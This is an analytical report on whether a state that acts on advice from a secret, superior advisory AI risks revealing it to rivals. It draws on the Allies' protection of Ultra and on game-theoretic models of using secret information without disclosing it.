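# Acting on superior strategic advice and the risk of revealing the AI behind it

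## What acting on secret advice can give away

A state that secretly has a better strategic adviser than its rivals gains nothing until it acts on the advice, and its rivals can watch what it does. Suppose a government takes advice from an AI system that its neighbour doesn't know exists, and wins three negotiations in a row against that neighbour, over the fee for gas crossing its territory, a fishing boundary and the repayment of an old debt. Each time, it makes an opening offer that its own diplomats find odd, holds out longer than they would have dared, and settles close to the worst terms the neighbour would have accepted. After the third defeat, the neighbour's foreign ministry starts searching its files for the reason it lost.

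The government in this example faces an *intelligence dilemma*: using a secret advantage risks exposing it, while not using it wastes it. The problem is much older than AI. Gaudion (2021), writing for the US Army War College, described it as the choice of whether to act on intelligence for an immediate gain and risk exposing the source. Oehlen (2025), in *Enigma*, an economic study of codebreaking in the Second World War, treats it as a trade-off common to many competitive settings. The best-known case is the Allies' protection of Ultra, the intelligence they drew from broken German ciphers.

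An *advisory AI* is an AI system that recommends decisions to a state's leaders, who remain the ones to act. The definition excludes systems that command forces or run operations on their own. The *holder* is the state that has the better advisory AI, and a *rival* is a state that lacks it and observes the holder's decisions and their results. The exclusion matters for secrecy because it means a human decision always comes between the advice and anything a rival can see. Leaders may reject, delay or weaken the advice, so the rival has to guess how much of what it sees came from the AI and how much from the leaders.

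### Four things an action may reveal

The neighbour could learn four separate things from its defeats, and they would not all do the holder the same harm.

At a minimum, the neighbour could learn that the other side has some advantage. After three bad settlements in a row, it has reason to suspect a leak, a bribed official, intercepted messages or an unusually gifted negotiator, and it can protect itself without deciding which is the cause. It can change its ciphers, tell fewer people its minimum terms, bring in a mediator or refuse to bargain one-to-one. Some of these steps would make an advisory AI's recommendations less useful even if nobody in the ministry had thought of an AI.

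A rival that blames a spy for the holder's success will question its own staff. If it learns that the advantage comes from an AI, it will instead look at the holder's data centres, its developers and the people who run the system, and start to wonder whether it could have such an AI too. This report uses *attribution* to mean the rival's conclusion about what caused the holder's success. A wrong attribution may suit the holder very well.

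How much a rival gains by responding depends on how good the adviser is. Any foreign ministry can now consult a commercial AI model, so learning only that the holder uses AI is of little use to a rival. A rival would have no reason to launch an emergency programme if it thought the holder's system was slightly better than the commercial ones, but it might make responding its main priority if it thought the system was better than any human strategist. The system's quality is hard to judge from outcomes, though. The neighbour knows the terms it got but not the terms a competent human team would have won from it in the same talks, and three results are a small sample.

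Outcomes reveal least about how to copy the adviser. Engineers can take apart a captured weapon, but a gas contract contains no model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system), training data or account of method. A rival can still imitate moves, such as an opening offer that worked, without owning the system that proposed them. If the rival's own developers see evidence that such an adviser can exist, they also learn that their money will not be wasted, which might greatly help a programme short of funds or confidence.

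A holder may be able to tolerate some of this exposure. If everyone already assumes that it uses AI, it loses little by confirming that, as long as others remain unsure how good the system is.

### The chain from a good decision to a damaging response

For exposure through action to hurt the holder, six things must all be true:

1. The holder's decisions are better than they would have been without the AI.
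2. The rival can see the results.
3. The rival notices that the results are unusual.
4. The rival attributes them to an AI.
5. The rival responds.
6. The response works.

The later sections test these links, some of which are weaker than they look, beginning with the assumption that the decisions are better. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases and hand their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". An adviser like that would not produce a run of successes for a rival to explain. AI can also be wrong. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), in a letter to President Trump, cited press reports that the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Errors by today's ordinary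 systems are poor evidence about an adviser that outperforms human strategists, but they mean that a government could wrongly believe it was a holder. There is also an argument that better decisions rarely decide wars.

For the middle of the chain, Oehlen offers a usable template. It is a model of codebreaking, so it applies to advisory AI only by analogy. Two players, the Allies and Germany, meet over two periods. The Allies are either a high-capacity type, with superior intelligence, or a low-capacity type, and Germany knows only the probability *p* that they are the high type. In the first period the Allies choose how much success to aim for, *s*₁, which might be the number of ships to save. Germany cannot observe *s*₁. It observes

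*z* = *s*₁ + *ε*,

where *ε* is random noise spread evenly between −*φ*/2 and *φ*/2. From *z* Germany forms a belief about which type it faces, and then decides whether to pay for a security upgrade. If it pays, the Allies' costs in the second period become those of the low type, whichever type they were before. In equilibrium Germany upgrades only when its belief that it faces the high type passes a cutoff, in other words when Allied results look too good. High-capacity Allies know this and hold back in the first period to make an upgrade less likely.

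For advisory AI, *p* is the rival's prior suspicion that the holder has a superior adviser, *φ* measures how far luck and other causes blur the results, and the upgrade is the rival's response. Two of the model's assumptions fit this case badly. First, Germany in the model already knows which secret to suspect, whereas a neighbour puzzling over three lost negotiations would have to think of a superior adviser as an explanation. Second, the model assumes that the upgrade always succeeds. A rival that concludes it faces an AI has no cipher to change. It can try to steal the system, attack it, or turn to *matching* (building or buying an equally good adviser without theft), but any of these can fail. Even if theft or matching succeeds, the holder still has its adviser and has lost only its position as the only state with one.

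Whether the rival responds at all depends on what it believes, and it may overestimate the other side's progress. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about progress in AI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, and that a state might launch a preventive attack to stop a rival's "real or imagined" advance. He also describes a milder course in which China could be content to follow closely behind the United States. Espionage would then be a priority, and an attack would probably be counterproductive.

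*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the harsher possibility further, suggesting that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, or very rapid self-improvement. The paper also gives reasons to doubt this, since cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme and strikes on data centres would pit nuclear-armed states against each other. A few good bargains are much weaker evidence of such an explosion than visible, accelerating progress in AI itself, and it seems unlikely that any government would risk a war because of them.

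Theft is a more plausible response, and it might well work. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading AI companies were far from ready to stop capable state attackers from stealing their technology.

Because all six links must hold, the whole chain is less likely than any single link. If each link held with a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the chain would hold about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). These numbers are only an illustration, and they could falsely reassure a holder, because the risk recurs with every use. The links also tend to become more likely together, since a much better adviser produces larger successes, which are easier to see, harder to put down to luck and more worth responding to.

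### What rivals already know

Governments' use of AI is no secret. The US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and uses its own system, StateChat, across the department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, said openly that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. Dmitriev said a negotiator can ask it what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make the text better reflect Russia's position. The Russian news agency APN reported the remark in *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), adding that it was unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, since the envoy had earlier described conversations with Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok.

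A state can still hide how good its adviser is and how far its leaders follow it. Even after leaders' use of AI becomes public, their reliance on it can remain uncertain. In December 2025, according to press reports, President Trump spent hours in the Oval Office with Musk, asking Grok questions, including how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his downfall, and US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later. But no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an agency report in The Korea Times. Two senior Democrats in Congress have asked the White House to keep the prompts and answers to find out whether it did.

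*House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) recounts that the session came to light because an official who had been in the room described it. There is no public sign that anyone had already deduced the AI's involvement from the raid. This is a weak test of whether observers can make such deductions, because Grok is a commercial product, its reported answer was an ordinary opinion, and foreign intelligence services do not publish what they deduce. But a talkative official, as here, or a defector or a hacked server can reveal a secret adviser however carefully its holder behaves abroad.

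There is now good reason to think that the best systems are much better than anything a rival could buy. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than their public ones. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A government with access to such a model might have a better adviser than its rivals could obtain, but this is conjecture. The advances Mills lists are in reasoning across fields such as mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and skill in these may not carry over to bargaining with a foreign government.

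Outsiders have already seen some of what these models can do, as Mills also observes. A mathematician at Anthropic used a non-public research version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof revealed a capability that outsiders could not otherwise inspect. But the analogy with statecraft is imperfect. The mathematician named the system, so nobody had to work out where the proof came from. Experts could also check that the proof was correct, and they already knew how many people had tried and failed. Outsiders who see a state obtain a favourable fishing boundary have no comparable way to measure the ability of the system that advised it.

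### How little has been written

Very little has been published on whether acting on an AI's advice would expose the AI. The Kreps and colleagues collection, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, covers related questions. In it, Sarah Kreps notes that AI lacks visible indicators of strength such as missile counts, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She adds that China might expect secrecy to give it a first-mover advantage in modelling crises or in strategic deception, which is close to the position of a holder. But the signs of capability she discusses are of the kind found in published evaluations and the scale of computing, and Mueller is concerned with attacks on AI development. Neither considers what a rival could infer from the holder's diplomacy.

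Other writers also start from AI as a source of strategic advantage but address different questions. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) imagines states guided by AI models that compete mostly against one another. Mazarr tried out scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and worries mainly that strategy made at machine speed would leave human leaders as onlookers. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) study AI that combines satellite images, phone-location data, social media and documents into one system that analysts can query. They recommend ways for states to stay competitive in building it.

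There is also little formal theory, even about ordinary secrets. Oehlen knew of no earlier model in which restraint in using intelligence resulted from both sides' strategic choices. In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod analyzed the problem with a single decision-maker and assumed that using the secret once destroyed it. There is no public record of a state facing the dilemma with an advisory AI, and a state that handled it well would leave no such record. The evidence has to come by analogy from people who had another hidden advantage and had to decide how much of it to use.

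## The case for sparing use, drawn from the protection of Ultra

One answer to the intelligence dilemma is to use the advantage sparingly, and the people who protected Ultra, the Allies' intelligence from broken enemy ciphers, had strong reasons to do so. Strictly, "Ultra" was only a security marking for outgoing signals, according to Beesly's *The British View*, and the British Admiralty spoke of "Special Intelligence" instead. The work centred on Bletchley Park, a country estate in Buckinghamshire, where the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. They read German army, navy and air force messages enciphered on Enigma, an electromechanical machine, and broke both a more complex German cipher used between the highest commands and an Italian machine cipher that carried shipping messages. German decrypts alone rose to 90,000 a month, according to *The Influence of ULTRA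 in the Second World War* (1993) by Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

Commanders learned from Ultra what the enemy was doing, whereas an advisory AI would recommend what to do about it. The analogy is still close on the question of how to act on something secret while the enemy watches.

### Why one careless success seemed too costly

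The people protecting Ultra knew that the German ciphers had nearly defeated them. Bletchley needed new machines, German operators' mistakes and captured material to read most Enigma traffic, and Hinsley thought the Germans' confidence in their system was almost justified. He said that if the Germans had confirmed it was unsafe, the steps needed to secure it would have been "not easy but not impossible".

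The Germans also relied on the same machine for many ciphers. At one time they were running about fifty, for the armed forces, the railways and the secret service, each with its own settings. New settings would have shut Bletchley out of one cipher for a time, but a redesign of the machine might have shut it out of many. A commander who attacked one convoy carelessly therefore risked intelligence that other commanders needed. Because the commander would get the benefit of the attack and others would suffer most of the loss, it made sense for London to set the rules.

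The potential loss from exposing Ultra also grew as the war went on. According to Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), the Allies had estimated the number, identity and location of 58 German divisions in the west before the Normandy landings of June 1944, and got all but two operationally important items right. If the British had exposed the source to sink a convoy in 1941, they might not have had it in 1944, and nobody in 1941 could have said how useful it would be by then.

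A temporary loss of Ultra gave some idea of the harm a permanent loss could do. In February 1942 the U-boats, Germany's submarines, began using a four-wheel Enigma instead of the three-wheel one, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes that autumn, Allied shipping losses rose steeply. Losses fell markedly once Bletchley had broken the new key, even though more U-boats were on patrol. But Ultra was not the only influence on losses. In March 1943 they again came close to an unsustainable level because there were too many U-boats for convoys to steer around.

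Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by two to four years. Other historians have put the figure as low as a few months, but even that would make Ultra far more valuable than any single convoy.

A state with an advisory AI would also risk all its later successes for the sake of one, but less would be at stake, because the state would still have its adviser if the AI were discovered.

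### Who could know, and what they could do with it

Bletchley normally sent field commanders summaries or paraphrases of decrypts, which protected the source better than the full text. Radio operators sent these in Britain's strongest cipher to a Special Liaison Unit, a small party attached to each major headquarters, whose members held low ranks to avoid attention. The liaison officer took the summary to the commander, who was often the only person there cleared to know where it came from. The officer stayed while the commander read it, then took it back and destroyed it. By the end of the war, about forty of these units were working around the world.

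The liaison officer also had to stop the commander from acting too obviously on the information. This was awkward for a junior officer, and some commanders resented it. When persuasion failed, Group Captain Frederick Winterbotham, the Royal Air Force officer who ran the system, flew out to settle the dispute. The American cryptologist Louis Tordella thought very little of Winterbotham's later book on the subject, but in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham* he called the control measures extreme, necessary and successful.

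Churchill enforced the rules himself. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) quotes a telegram of November 1941 in which he told General Auchinleck, the British commander in the Middle East, to let none of the material into the battle zone "except as statements on your own authority with no trace of origin". Two days later Churchill told Auchinleck to burn the material while at the front.

A government with a secret advisory AI could do the same, with its leaders presenting the advice as their own judgement. This would probably be harder than it was for Auchinleck, who passed on facts about the enemy that a general might have learned in several ways. Colleagues who know how a leader usually thinks may find an uncharacteristic plan harder to account for than such facts.

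Secrecy caused delays, and the authorities sometimes relaxed it to save time. In July 1942, with the German general Erwin Rommel threatening Egypt, they allowed staff in Cairo to decrypt one especially useful Enigma key locally. Hinsley calls this one of the rare exceptions to the wartime rules.

### The agent who did not exist

In 1940 British intelligence began attributing decrypts to "Boniface", an invented master spy with a network of agents across Germany. Churchill liked the name because an enemy who saw it would assume the British had a super agent, according to a history of Ultra released by the US Department of Defense. Boniface was a form of *cover*, a believable alternative explanation for a success that came from a secret source. A German who believed in Boniface would look for a traitor rather than change the ciphers.

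The Boniface fiction had a smaller role than its fame suggests. The London Review of Books' review of *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945*, a history by the Bletchley veteran Ralph Bennett, describes it as a hasty device, adopted because decrypts arrived before there was a procedure for briefing their recipients. With a few possible exceptions, later recipients learned the truth. The fiction survived for a time mainly in London departments, where officials who knew about Ultra worked beside others who did not. The Admiralty never used it, but Churchill was fond of it and kept writing about Boniface until the end of the war.

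Britain told similar stories to the Soviet Union. In April 1941 Churchill sent Stalin a warning drawn from Enigma and pretended that it came from a British agent, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Hinsley recalled that after Germany invaded, London sent Moscow regular summaries and claimed that high-ranking German officers were passing the information through Switzerland. Around the time of the battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was giving Moscow the decrypts themselves, but the British did not know this and kept up the story about the officers.

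### The Mediterranean convoys

The British put the most effort into cover for Ultra in the Mediterranean, where the German and Italian armies in North Africa depended on supplies shipped across the sea. In June 1941 Bletchley broke the Italian machine cipher. Hammond writes in *Air Power and the British Anti-Shipping Campaign in the Mediterranean, 1940-1944* that from then on the British knew in advance when almost every Italian convoy or single ship would sail, and often the route and the ships involved.

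Staff at headquarters first chose which ships to attack. They then sent an aircraft or submarine to a position from which it would see the ships, without telling the crew why. The crew reported the sighting by radio, and the attack began only after the Axis had intercepted the report. Hinsley insisted that commanders had to follow this procedure for every ship. According to secondary accounts, commanders also sent two or three extra search missions to other areas so that crews would not wonder why a single search always found the convoy. Crews who became suspicious might have revealed their suspicions in a bar or under interrogation.

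In November 1941 Churchill feared that a British naval signal from Malta, the island from which many of the attacks came, had breached security by giving details of a convoy. Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, replied that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts. Menzies had an obvious interest in reassuring the prime minister, but the exchange, which Gilbert found in the archives, shows that both men were already judging attacks by whether a sighting could explain them.

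According to Hinsley, the Axis concluded that the British had 400 submarines and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had 25 submarines and three reconnaissance aircraft. Hinsley gave these figures in a talk half a century later, and they are best taken as a rough indication of how badly the Axis misjudged British strength. The three aircraft can only have been a low point, since Hammond reports that the number of Maryland reconnaissance aircraft at Malta rose to 23 in 1941, before losses and transfers cut it by almost half.

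The searches also had a practical purpose. A decrypt might give a route and a sailing date, but an attacking aircraft still had to find the ships. The search aircraft flew up and down a box of sea until it saw them or gave up, and strike aircraft without radar or homing equipment found their targets only 33 per cent of the time in daylight. Reconnaissance aircraft were still essential much later in the campaign. In December 1942 a British naval squadron called Force Q sank all four merchant ships in a convoy bound for Tunisia, and *The End in North Africa and the Shipping Crisis* credits both intelligence and the reconnaissance aircraft that lit up the target with flares. The cover therefore took fairly little extra effort, because the British had to do much of the searching anyway. By analogy, a state that already employs able negotiators and spies would have a ready explanation for its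 successes without having to do much more.

The Italians may have unknowingly helped the deception. *The Other Ultra*, by the historians O'Hara and Cernuschi (2013), challenges the accepted view of Ultra's part in the campaign. In a passage reproduced in *New article on ULTRA in the Med* (2013), they write that Italian naval codebreakers could read low-grade radio messages from British aircraft, often in less than an hour. If the messages included sighting reports, the Italians had good evidence for the wrong explanation of how the British had found their ships. They would also have had some warning of the attack, a drawback of the cover that the British could not have considered because they did not know the Italians were reading the messages.

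### How much the British sank

Ultra helped to sink about half the ships supplying North Africa only during the worst periods for the Axis, though accounts often omit that qualification. In the 1993 talk, Hinsley put losses at 40 to 60 per cent "at two or three stages" of the war, with 60 per cent just before the battles of Gazala and Alamein. The 1992 lecture gives more precise and less dramatic figures. Losses rose from 20 to 50 per cent of ships sailed in late 1941, and were 33 per cent of cargo in the second half of August 1942 and 45 per cent in October, when the main battle of Alamein began.

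The claim about Gazala looks wrong. That battle began in May 1942, and Hammond counts only eleven merchant vessels sunk between January and June. O'Hara and Cernuschi, in a passage quoted in *New article on ULTRA in the Med*, examined the two months before the battle of Alam el Halfa, which ended on 2 September 1942. They concluded that Hinsley had credited Ultra with sinkings that had nothing to do with signals intelligence or with traffic to Africa. This weakens the claim that Ultra decided the supply war, but the British still had a large number of attacks to explain.

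Cover hid the source but did not prevent retaliation. The losses of late 1941 led the Germans to strengthen their air forces in the Mediterranean and move 21 U-boats there from the Atlantic. Their bombers then attacked Malta, making 263 raids in January 1942 alone. Hinsley concluded that these measures neutralised Malta and so cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts, because the British could read the sailing messages but do little about them. The Germans would probably have attacked Malta whatever they believed about the source, because many of the attacks that caused the losses did come from there. A state hiding an advisory AI could have the same problem, since a rival that attributed the state's successes to its talented foreign minister could try to discredit the minister.

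### The message to Naples

Secondary accounts also describe a convoy that the British attacked without a cover story. Five ships left Naples with essential supplies at a critical moment in the North African fighting, and there was no time to arrange a sighting. The decision went to Churchill, and the British sank all five ships. The attack made the Germans suspect a security breach, so the Allies radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples. In some versions, the Germans decrypted the message and believed it.

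The evidence for this story is thin. When an audience member asked Hinsley in 1993 how the British had disguised Ultra, he did not mention the story, and his statement that every ship had to be sighted before it was attacked would, if literally true, rule the story out.

There is better evidence for a scare in March 1943. Gilbert reports that on 9 March the British learned from decrypts that the Germans had become suspicious of how good British intelligence was, though the British later learned that the Germans still did not suspect Enigma. A few days later the German air command in Tunis concluded from Allied activity on 13 March that someone had betrayed the courses of two convoys. A file described by History Commons contains a report of this conclusion, along with signals, prompted by Churchill, in which Menzies and commanders in the field discussed how to act on signals intelligence without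 compromising it. The file's description gives no year, but the details fit 1943.

Convoy attacks did arouse suspicion, and Churchill did intervene, but the known response on this occasion was a warning to his own side. The British may well have sent a message to an imaginary spy at some point, which would have been consistent with Boniface. Without a supporting document, though, the Naples story is an anecdote and weak evidence.

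### Coventry

The best-known example of restraint almost certainly never happened. In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the first extensive account of how the Allies used Ultra, Winterbotham claimed that decrypts had given clear warning of the air raid that devastated Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. He said Churchill decided against special countermeasures because they might have shown the Germans that the British were reading Enigma.

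Historians and Bletchley veterans have rejected the claim. Decrypts warned of a major raid but left several possible targets, and the British identified Coventry only late that afternoon, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers. Their countermeasures failed. Churchill was leaving London for the country when he heard that the capital might be the target, and he went back to watch from the roof of the Air Ministry. Peter Calvocoressi, who had worked at Bletchley, wrote that Ultra never mentioned Coventry, while Bennett thought it had pointed to somewhere in the Midlands. In either account, Churchill lacked a clear warning with time to act on it.

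Winterbotham wrote from memory, without access to the official records. Tordella judged that the book resembled the truth in outline but that "much of it is purely imaginary". Hinsley found "no substance" in claims that Ultra was valuable during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign that included the Coventry raid. The story therefore does not support the idea that protecting a source like Ultra requires a government to let its own people die.

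### Yamamoto

American commanders took a much more open risk in the Pacific. On 14 April 1943 US codebreakers decrypted a message detailing an upcoming visit to Balalae, in the Solomon Islands, by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. Four days later American fighters shot down his aircraft and killed him. The message was in JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code, and the US Navy depended on reading that code for much of its intelligence.

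The Americans understandably thought this target worth the risk. Many people considered Yamamoto irreplaceable, and the Americans had no reason to expect a second chance to kill him, whereas a convoy that escaped would probably be followed by another. But the attack was also unusually likely to expose the source of the intelligence. Bombers could find a convoy on a busy route by luck, but luck was a less plausible explanation for fighters meeting one admiral's aircraft at the right place and time.

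American codebreakers continued to help the war against Japan after Yamamoto's death. From July 1943 the US Army decrypted a Japanese code that carried the positions of supply ships, which helped submarines and aircraft sink much of the Japanese merchant fleet. But this was a different code from JN-25, so the Army's success doesn't prove that the Americans could still read JN-25 after killing Yamamoto. Even if they could, that wouldn't prove the decision to kill him was sound, because they may have been lucky.

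### Holding back or explaining away

The Allies sometimes held back from using Ultra in order to protect it. They often delayed attacking a U-boat in mid-Atlantic until a search aircraft could appear to find it by chance. Churchill wanted to send the Soviets more intelligence than the officials protecting Ultra would allow. When the campaign in Tunisia went badly in late 1942, the government could not fully explain the setbacks to the public for fear of revealing how it knew the reasons.

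In the Mediterranean, though, the British relied mainly on cover. Hinsley described staff asking which five of seventeen ships to sink first and which five second, a question more about the order of attacks than about whether to attack. Churchill was anxious about secrecy but pressed commanders to use the intelligence they had. In November 1941 he urged the Mediterranean fleet to intercept ships approaching Benghazi, including two carrying aviation fuel, and Gilbert records that both were sunk within 24 hours.

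In Oehlen's model of codebreaking, the Allies guard the secret by aiming for less success. With good cover, they could instead aim for greater success and let the Axis credit the results to reconnaissance. The Allies seem to have rationed attacks they could not explain much more strictly than those they could.

Using Ultra only to avoid the enemy could also arouse suspicion. In the Atlantic in 1941 the British used it mainly to steer convoys away from U-boats, and Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping in the second half of the year. But the Germans could see that they had more U-boats at sea and were finding fewer convoys, and Hinsley said they became most suspicious in the Atlantic. The British responded by spreading a rumour, through prisoners' letters home and captured airmen, of radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles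 away. A German inquiry accepted the radar explanation and cleared Enigma.

Besides taking these precautions, the British were lucky. Hinsley thought Ultra stayed secret mainly because the Axis powers underestimated the methods and machines used against their ciphers. German experts already considered it close to impossible that the ciphers were being broken, which made the British stories about spies and radar easier to believe. A government hiding an advisory AI could not count on its rivals to make a similar mistake, because they would already be using AI themselves.

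## How much of an advantage can be used without revealing it

A holder deciding how much of its adviser's guidance to follow would be wise to plan for a rival that reasons better than the Germans did about Enigma. Game theorists have studied this harder case since the 1960s. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968 in which they worked out how a player should use secret knowledge against an opponent who watches every move and draws the right conclusions. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the 1995 book that finally published the reports, Sorin writes that they were very hard to obtain but laid the foundations of a whole field.

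In the basic model, one game is drawn at random from a known list, and two players play it repeatedly. The informed player learns which game it is. The opponent knows only the odds of each game being drawn, and sees the moves in each round but not the resulting payoffs. The games are zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses.

### When using the secret gives it away

Renault's (2008) survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* illustrates the problem with a few small examples, one of which can be pictured as a dispute over seabed gas. Suppose the gas lies either north or south of a line, with equal probability, and only one state knows which. Each year that state applies for a plot on one side, and its opponent simultaneously objects to one side. An objection blocks any application on the same side. An unblocked plot with gas under it is worth 1, and every other result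 is worth 0. Nobody drills until the end, so the opponent can learn where the gas is only from the applications.

The informed state could apply on the gas side every year. In the first year the opponent has to guess, and blocks the application half the time, so the informed state earns 1/2 on average. But the opponent learns from the application where the gas is, so from the second year on it objects on that side and the informed state earns nothing more.

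The state could instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin each year. This is a *non-revealing strategy*: the state's actions don't depend on the secret, so an observer learns nothing about it from them. The state picks the gas side half the time, and the opponent, who is still guessing, blocks half of those applications, so the state earns 1/4 a year on average. Both approaches have earned 1/2 after two years. After three years, tossing a coin has earned 3/4, and its lead keeps growing.

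If the state knows when the dispute will end, it can toss the coin until the last year and then apply on the gas side. Over three years this earns 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. In a long dispute, though, one good final year barely changes the average, which stays close to what a state with no secret would earn. Renault's bound implies that no strategy in this game can guarantee an average of more than 1/4 + 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, which is at most 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000.

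Some secrets need less protection than this. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player should use its secret from the start, because in each game it has a move that works equally well whether or not the opponent knows which game they are playing.

### Revealing part of the secret

In some games, full use and full concealment are also both poor choices. In the next example, the informed player chooses Top or Bottom, and the opponent chooses Left, Middle or Right. The two games are again equally likely, and the numbers are the informed player's winnings.

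| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows which game is being played can hold the informed player to 0 by playing Middle in game A or Left in game B. An informed player who always picks Top in A and Bottom in B reveals the game, and so soon earns nothing. A player who ignores the information does no better, because the opponent can play Right every time, and the gains and losses from Right cancel out.

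The best plan is a *partially revealing strategy*, which shifts the opponent's belief about the secret without settling it. Before the first round, the informed player chooses a row at random. In game A it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in game B it does the reverse. It then plays that row in every round. An opponent who sees Top now believes that the game is A with probability 3/4, and can learn nothing more because the row never changes. Given that belief, the opponent expects to lose an average of 3 a round by playing Left and 1 by playing Middle or Right. The informed player therefore earns at least 1 a round, compared with 0 from full use or full concealment.

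The plan works because Right is a good defence only for an opponent who is evenly unsure, and Left and Middle are good only for one who is almost certain. By analogy, a holder might profit from a rival suspicious enough to drop its general precautions but not sure enough to pick the correct specific one. A holder would need to know its rival's beliefs very well to aim for this.

### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

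The theorem gives the long-run value of the secret for every game of this kind. Let *p* be the probability the opponent assigns to game A, and let *u*(*p*) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round at that belief if it ignores its secret. In the gas dispute, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the opponent thinks the two games are equally likely. In the game in the table, *u*(*p*) is 0 at *p* = 0, 1/2 and 1, and rises to 1 at *p* = 1/4 and 3/4.

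By choosing how its first move depends on the secret, the informed player can move the opponent to any set of beliefs *p*ₛ, each arising with probability *λ*ₛ, as long as these beliefs average out to the starting belief *p*. If it then stops using the secret, it earns *u*(*p*ₛ) a round. The best result it can get in this way is

cav *u*(*p*) = max Σ *λ*ₛ *u*(*p*ₛ), where Σ *λ*ₛ *p*ₛ = *p*.

The function cav *u* is the concave envelope of *u*. On a graph, it is the line that a string would follow if someone stretched it tightly over the top of the curve. Writing *v*_T(*p*) for the average value per round of a game of *T* rounds, the theorem is

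lim *v*_T(*p*) = cav *u*(*p*) as *T* → ∞.

The most the informed player can earn over a long enough period is the envelope's value at the opponent's starting belief. In the gas dispute, the curve is already a dome, so the envelope matches it and the state should reveal nothing. In the game in the table, the curve dips to 0 at *p* = 1/2, but the envelope runs straight from one peak to the other at a height of 1. The gap between the envelope and the curve is what the player gains by revealing part of its secret.

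The informed player can't beat this value because an opponent who reasons correctly expects its belief to stay the same on average. A belief like that must eventually settle down. Renault also shows that the expected size of the change in the opponent's belief in each round equals the degree to which the informed player's move depended on the secret. So by the time the belief has settled, the informed player has almost stopped using what it knows.

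Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, found that an informed player can guarantee the same value for a much wider range of long-run goals while revealing information only once, at the beginning. Their result does not cover payoffs that count early rounds more heavily than later ones. Aumann and Maschler's strategies remain close to optimal for a player who discounts the future slightly, but a government facing an election next year may discount it heavily.

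The opponent can limit the damage without uncovering the secret. Renault describes a strategy the opponent can use without knowing how the informed player is playing. The opponent keeps a running average of what it would be losing under each possible game, and adjusts its moves so that none of these averages stays above a set limit. A rival could do something similar by taking precautions against a spy, a broken cipher and a superior adviser at once.

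All this assumes that the opponent sees every move. Sorin points out that when it sees only signals of those moves, the informed player can use its secret without revealing it, as long as its moves produce the same signals whichever game is the true one. The theorem still holds, but these strategies now count as non-revealing, so *u* can be higher. British search flights in the Mediterranean worked in roughly this way, since an Axis radio operator would hear the same sighting report whether the British had read the convoy's sailing orders or had been lucky. Temporary gains can also last longer. Renault reports that the average can fall towards its long-run value as slowly as 1/*T*^(1/3), compared with 1/√*T* when the opponent sees every move.

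### A rival that counts successes

In Aumann and Maschler's model, the opponent already knows that the other player has private information and only has to work out what it is. A rival watching the holder of a strategic AI may be unsure whether the holder has any special information at all. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a situation closer to this one. The idea came from an experiment by Lee, but Wang illustrates it with Enigma and aims to spell out the statistical method that Alan Turing promises in the film *The Imitation Game* for deciding which attacks to stop.

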